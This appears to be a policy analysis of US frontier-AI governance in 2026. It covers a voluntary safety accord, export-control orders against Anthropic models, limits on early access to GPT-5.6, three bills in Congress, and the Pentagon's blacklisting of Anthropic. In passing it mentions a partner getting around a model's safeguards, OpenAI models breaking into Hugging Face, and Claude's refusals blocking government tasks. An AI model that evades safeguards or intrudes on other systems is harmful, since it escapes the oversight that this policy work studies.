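| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent evaluator assess the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
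| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the other three layers | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Alignment here means whether a model does what its developer intends. The controls must also cover biological and chemical threats, so the accord is broader than the NSA's cyber benchmark.

Under the accord, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to audit against. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could adopt six different sets. But the accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and establish shared standards and best practices, which might eventually fix the problem.

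In financial auditing, a company also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. But the auditor applies published accounting rules, answers to a regulator and can be sued if it approves false figures. The accord places none of these constraints on AI auditors, though Illinois's audits will at least be required by law.

### What could make the promises hold

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Companies may still keep their word, because breaking it would damage their reputation, lead to tougher rules or lose them government business.

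Reputation works only if outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its promise. The best evidence on this comes from the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies, starting in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54 percent.

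These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero, and companies have some reason not to reveal how they protect their weights. But this secrecy is a serious problem for a promise that relies on reputation, because a company gains little by being careful if outsiders can't tell it from a careless one.

CAISI's agreements avoid this problem because the tester knows whether it has received a model. Most of the accord's promises are more like the one about model weights. Outsiders will see whether a company announces a plan by December 31, but they will find it much harder to judge whether its internal team is any good or whether the auditor saw the models that mattered.

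Fear of later action could help, since the accord mentions that its measures may eventually become laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as if the job were done. The threat of a new statute is weak as long as Trump opposes one, but the administration's AI task force could strengthen it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That puts its deadline around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last date. Companies have a good reason to look diligent until the task force's deadline, though that reason may weaken afterwards.

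The threat of sudden action by officials is more credible than the threat of a law. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in the article, thinks a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. If she is right, companies will keep their promises, but calling those promises voluntary will no longer be very accurate.

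Government business is a milder incentive to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the June order contains no penalty for staying out. But a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other developers' models.

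Officials also argue that ordinary business law will do the enforcing. According to Curi, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and others in the administration believe that outside audits and reports to the board have severe consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells the directors about a dangerous flaw and the company assures investors that all is well, the investors may be able to sue. This could matter a lot for Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, whose shares trade publicly, but probably less for OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing.

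Securities law protects investors, however, and a company can comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Basu reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". California's SB 53 may offer a better legal route, because a developer could make the accord's controls enforceable by writing them into its safety framework under that law. The accord includes no request that companies do this.

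### Secrecy, speed and who benefits

Kupor's main defense of the voluntary approach is that AI changes too fast for legislation, so rules based on today's knowledge could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. Recent timelines partly support this. Officials finished the August framework in two months, while California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53.

But Congress could make testing compulsory and leave the technical details to an agency that can revise them, as New York did with its reporting rules. The need for speed is a much stronger reason to avoid fixed thresholds in a law than to have no law.

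A better argument for cooperation is that good tests need expertise from both sides. Developers know their models, and the government knows things about weapons and foreign hackers that it can't share widely. A company fighting the government in court may offer as little help as the law allows. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that cooperation can at least get models to qualified testers.

ARI (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the free-market groups R Street and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but asked it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also pointed out that Congress could hardly write good AI laws without knowing what the administration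 was already doing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the framework was still unpublished.

The groups have the stronger argument. The NSA has sound reasons to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments could learn what worries American officials. Neither reason applies to the name of the agency in charge, the kinds of model it reviews or the way a company can dispute a finding.

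Secrecy also favors the companies that already know the rules. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August discussions. A start-up building a closed model can't easily plan for a review whose threshold it has never seen. The letter warned of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, though so far no one has shown that this has happened. Large developers also bear most of the burden of the reviews, and it's hard to tell from outside whether the advantages outweigh the delay.

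Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, because companies racing one another make unsafe decisions that harm the public. A voluntary test does little about that race, since a developer that skips it can launch up to 30 days sooner than a rival that doesn't. R Street's Adam Thierer fears the arrangement is too strong, and told readers to expect a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden, as Nolan reported.

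Both criticisms could turn out to be right, for different companies. An official could be lenient with one developer by accepting a vague plan and a late audit, and strict with another by asking it to hold back a model for a few more weeks. A company worried about its contracts or export permissions would probably agree to the delay. Neither company's competitors could show that the treatment was unequal, since they have no published rule to compare it with. The delayed company would also struggle to challenge the delay in court, because on paper it chose to wait.

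## Licensing: the 2026 export-control order and the bills in Congress

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train, release or export a model until the government gives permission. Such a system would at least make it clear that a company's delay was required rather than voluntary. Congress has not created one for AI. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline, and several analysts now believe the United States already licenses frontier models without admitting it.

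### How a license works

Drug approval is a useful comparison. To sell a new drug, a company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its trial results. The law requires that the drug be safe for its intended use and that there be substantial evidence that it works. FDA reviewers decide, and if they refuse, they have to give reasons. The company can then ask for a hearing and appeal to a federal court. The government can also revoke an approval when new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe. It normally has to offer a hearing first, but in an emergency it can suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

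A license for AI models could have the same parts. A developer might submit its test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, describe its safeguards, and get a written answer within 60 days. Officials would decide whether the developer could release the model, but the system could still be arm's-length if the rules were public and a court could overturn an unjustified refusal.

The approval standard would be the hardest part of drug regulation to copy. Tests of an AI model measure what it did for a few evaluators over a few weeks, whereas drug trials measure what happens to patients. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes a June essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. It is hard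 to do both, because "unacceptable" leaves so much to the official's judgment that a judge can't easily find the standard was misapplied.

The effect of a license also depends on which step requires it. A license to release a model does not restrict its use inside the company. If developers needed a license to train a model, officials would have to judge their plans and security, because there would be no model to test yet.

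### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials and led to the June 2 executive order on voluntary testing. By the second week of June the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models so far.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic, the letter told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

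The two sides disagreed about what led to the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the problem was narrow and the weaknesses it exposed were minor. It also said that the government had known about these weaknesses before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

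The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, so the one it reported was probably real, but the public evidence doesn't settle how serious it was. Other facts raise doubts about the government's motives. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

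Access partly reopened on June 26, two weeks after the letter. The government lifted the remaining restrictions around the end of the month.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger that Sacks described. If a flaw lets users get dangerous help from a model, an American criminal can exploit it as easily as a foreign one, but an export control covers only foreigners. Americans lost access to the models too only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If the company had verified its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept selling the supposedly dangerous models to Americans.

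### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations cover technical information as well as physical goods. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague there is exporting them to France under the regulations.

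The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Whether the law supports the June order depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. The model weights are the easiest case, because they are plainly technology and anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. A control on the weights would therefore have applied almost only to Anthropic's foreign staff who were not permanent residents, and it might have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

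The government could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helped a foreign user build one might well qualify, but an ordinary answer, such as a recipe, would not. To justify banning every conversation, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two, and that depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

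The broadest theory, that any foreign use of the model is an export, fits the order as Anthropic described it but is also the weakest. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software that stays on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to foreign remote access. The vote suggests that the House doubted the government already had this power, but it doesn't prove that the power was missing, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm what they think is already true.

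Even some people who wanted the models shut down disliked the use of export law to do it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The announcement from Lieu's office treats the danger from Fable and Mythos as real, but says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against them.

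The restrictions ended in less than three weeks, so courts had little time to test any of these theories. The department could try to impose similar restrictions again.

### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day access to Anthropic's models partly reopened. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

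It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Yicai reported that officials had to approve each partner. The difference matters for the forecast because many regulated companies have to tell the government who their customers are, but very few need permission for each one.

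Gold Eagle, a program started in July, decides who gets early access. It gives officials a say over a developer's customers as well as its release dates. Early access lets a company repair its systems before attackers get the same tool. A company left off the list has to wait, and may be at a disadvantage if a competitor is on it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example of what could happen without public rules. Before an election, the administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, and nobody outside would know. The center is a liberal think tank critical of this administration, but a future Democratic president could favor the Democratic committee in the same way.

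### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, who wrote the center's article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also thinks this is licensing in all but name.

The administration says developers take part voluntarily. Officials can point to the June 2 order's clause on mandatory licensing, and they describe the action against Anthropic as a response to one company that wouldn't fix one problem. On this view, OpenAI acted responsibly by agreeing to a reasonable request during a tense month.

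The critics are literally right, at least about Anthropic. An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement, so if the letter was lawful, for more than two weeks Anthropic needed a license to let foreigners use its models.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. The center is "certain" that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It surely did, but that doesn't show what OpenAI would otherwise have done, or what officials would have done if it had refused. Altman's complaint suggests that the company would have preferred to launch. The Commerce Department has since reviewed top models from Google as well, so it is hard to describe the summer's events as a response to one stubborn company.

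The arrangement fairly clearly fails the opening section's test of published rules. The export regulations are public, but they don't specify how good at hacking a model can be before foreigners lose access to it, and the letter applied to one company but not to its competitors. The testing framework that officials finished in August was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer could still share a model with a foreign government. A company that wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to test its next model would have needed to know whether such sharing was allowed.

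Officials clearly had the final say over the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, in practice, of GPT-5.6. They used this power briefly. Anthropic's customers lost full access for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's general launch came 12 days after its preview. Neither episode shows the government deciding which models a company could train.

Anthropic was in a weak but not hopeless position to go to court. It had a written order to challenge and had already shown that it was willing to sue the government. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, all while its best products were off the market. OpenAI's position was even weaker,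 because a judge can't overturn a request that the company accepted.

"Licensing" is a good name for the effect of what the government did, but the procedure lacked the published requirements that an applicant for a drug license or a pilot's license can look up.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. With these changes, the government would still have an emergency power, and a company whose model was restricted would know what it had to disprove.

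### The three bills

By early December Congress had three serious proposals of this kind. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

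| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | It can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No release without its approval | The Commerce Secretary can block models that look unacceptably dangerous |
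| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can set them |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

MONITOR is the only one of the bills that requires a license for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, making them the third source to support the view that licensing already exists. Formalizing it could help the forecast, because officials would control releases either way, but a statute would require them to apply a public standard.

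FRONTIER leaves companies the most discretion. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. It is close to a national version of the state laws, and the July text in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's SB 53.

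Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer in the face of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If that had been the law in June, during the dispute over Fable 5, the department would have needed to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's account of the flaw would not have met that standard, but Sacks's might have.

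The July version would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas New York can charge that amount only once for a first violation. A violation that lasted a month could have cost a developer $30 million. That is still a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which was taking in about $137 million a day in late November, and the power to suspend a model would worry it much more.

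Private testers may depend on the companies they check, as the accord's auditors do. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verification organizations were independent of the AI industry. SAFE AI avoids the problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies, somewhat like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. For the forecast, this raises the opposite worry, that permanent on-site inspectors gradually become part of the companies' management.

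SAFE AI also has the broadest scope. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, which would close the gap in state laws for dangerous models that a company uses only internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions against third parties. If that rule had applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had a fairly simple claim. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists civil penalties, promises "due process", and describes the bill as a floor that states can exceed.

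The most unusual part of SAFE AI would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Drug regulators, by comparison, don't limit how quickly a company may make discoveries. Such limits could still be public, general and open to appeal, but they would involve officials in training decisions that neither the June order nor the GPT-5.6 request covered.

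SAFE AI's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the government's safety standards would arrive around September 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model without most of the provisions meant to ensure that the decision is made carefully.

None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The bills would still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Support can also change quickly. The July FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, and one of them, Scott Peters, praised it for replacing a patchwork of fifty state laws with uniform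 standards. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Congress has moved faster than its reputation suggests. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks passed between the first discussion draft of FRONTIER's core and its introduction as a bill, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

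### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

A common objection to licensing is that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff. That is 0.2 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 10 percent for a start-up that spends $200 million. The large developer also has people who know the regulators, and its existing practices are likely to become the standard that others must meet.

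Supporters of licensing reply that the rules can exempt small companies. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one supporter of the July FRONTIER Act said that the bill applied only to developers with substantial investments in AI research, so smaller ones could keep building. In the example above, a threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending would exempt the start-up. A challenger just above the threshold would spend less than 2 percent of its budget on the application, which would be a nuisance but one it could survive.

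The reply is convincing about the expense of applying but less so about the delay. A two-month wait hurts a company with one product and impatient investors more than it hurts Google, which has income from other businesses. A firm deadline for decisions would help, as would automatic approval if officials missed it, but automatic approval would be dangerous for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

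The leading companies don't act as though strict licensing would benefit them. Amodei did call for a power to block models. But Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic later circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER. A company that expected a license to keep its rivals out would presumably have asked for a stronger one.

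The present arrangement, which licensing would replace, already favors companies that know what the unpublished framework contains, and a start-up's investors can't estimate how long a review will take. A license with published requirements, a deadline for review and a right of appeal would cost the start-up money, but the start-up would know in advance what it had to do and how long the review could take.

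## Government purchasing as leverage

A government can influence an AI company without a licensing law by writing conditions into its purchasing contracts. A company that dislikes the conditions can normally sell to someone else. In 2026 the US government went much further with Anthropic. The company insisted on two limits to the military use of its models, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) responded by excluding it from military work and trying to stop every military contractor from dealing with it.

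### What a government customer can demand

Contract terms are the government's simplest tool for leverage. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A developer that signs such a contract can't forbid a legal use, even if it thinks its model is unfit for that use.

A company that wants sensitive government work must also meet security requirements. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 its model Claude received approval under FedRAMP, the government's program for checking the security of cloud services.

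In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. Under a July 2025 executive order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks this rule must pay for removing its model. Neutrality is a vague standard, so officials have wide discretion to decide which vendors have broken it.

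Some rules reach companies that never sign a federal contract. If the government has debarred a company, meaning excluded it for misconduct or similar reasons, federal contractors generally can't give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. Standard procedures let a company respond before it is debarred. Two national security laws let the government exclude a supplier faster if it poses a "supply chain risk". Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 for the Pentagon's most sensitive systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology across agencies. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic.

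### From classified work to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let its military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

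In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The word "lawful" therefore didn't reassure the company, since a use might be legal only because no legislator had foreseen it.

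Relations worsened after the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

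On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

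Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies from the Treasury to the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days.

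Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the 2018 act.

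| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials must fear | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

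The government mainly argued that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement carried by the Maryland radio station WFMD that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits only if officials called the company for approval in real time. He also feared that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during a war.

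Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in writing. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after the department installed it. The department and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims. By then the government had dropped its accusation that the company could interfere with an installed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond, and had shown no sign of considering milder measures. The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial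 ties with Anthropic. Lin's final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) instead saw a risk in Anthropic's control over Claude's training. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. An installed model may not change, but the department will want newer versions, and Anthropic will decide how to train them. Good intentions didn't matter, because the definition in the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

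Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers deceptive, subversive acts rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

Katsas is right that the Pentagon has to think about future versions, but that is a good reason to buy from someone else and a weaker one to call a company a security risk. The best-documented refusals occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a defense secretary could probably find a supply-chain risk at any of them. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make a "clean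 break" without examining how each contractor used Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. For now the designation under the 2018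 act stands, so Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain despite its victory in San Francisco.

The timing also made the right to sue less useful. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and didn't want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict. They ruled on the case 206 days after the designation, but the department had given its offices only 180 days to remove Claude.

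### How much money was at stake

The direct payments were so small that losing them would barely affect a developer's revenue. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

The indirect losses could have been much larger. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the department's agreement could pay in a year. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit in which it had a strong incentive to stress the damage, but the government didn't rebut it.

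Most of that damage would have come through other companies. An engineering firm might use Claude to write radar software for the Air Force and booking software for an airline. Under Hegseth's announcement, it would have had to drop Claude for both or give up its military work. The Justice Department later described the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for nonmilitary work. They could even use it as a general tool for writing national security software, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

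A cautious firm might still drop Claude everywhere, because keeping two sets of tools and proving which one it used on each project costs money. Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. In July, TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force's research laboratory had told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1.

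Anthropic was potentially most vulnerable through its cloud providers. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's computing power, also sells cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Amazon to choose between the two customers. Losing Amazon would have threatened Anthropic's ability to train and run its models, which losing a software contract could not do. The government never enforced the announcement that way, and its lawyers have stopped defending it.

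The measures that survived seem to have done Anthropic limited financial harm. The government cited news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her preliminary injunction of March 26 had already blocked the broadest measures. But Anthropic's business grew even though the exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force throughout.

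### What the pressure achieved

The record suggests that exclusion punished Anthropic without changing its terms or ownership. The company still refused to allow the two uses and has since issued a prospectus to sell shares to the public, while the department lost a product it had praised.

Anthropic had conceded more in ordinary bargaining. It gave up most of its restrictions in the months before the ultimatum, when it still hoped to keep the department's business. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that some compromise on the last two restrictions was possible too. The public attacks and the designation probably made a compromise harder, since Anthropic would have seemed to give in to threats.

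But Hegseth didn't need Anthropic to give in, because he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February break. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but had missed its late-August target because the model was built into so many systems. One of them was Maven, a Palantir platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence.

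The punishment may also influence other companies. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment. If OpenAI or Google now accepts a term it would otherwise have refused, there may be no lawsuit or public record of it.

### When both sides have more to lose

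As developers earn more from ordinary customers, a government contract matters less to them. If a company's commercial revenue grows tenfold while its federal revenue triples, the federal share falls by about 70 percent, and the threat of canceling the contract weakens accordingly.

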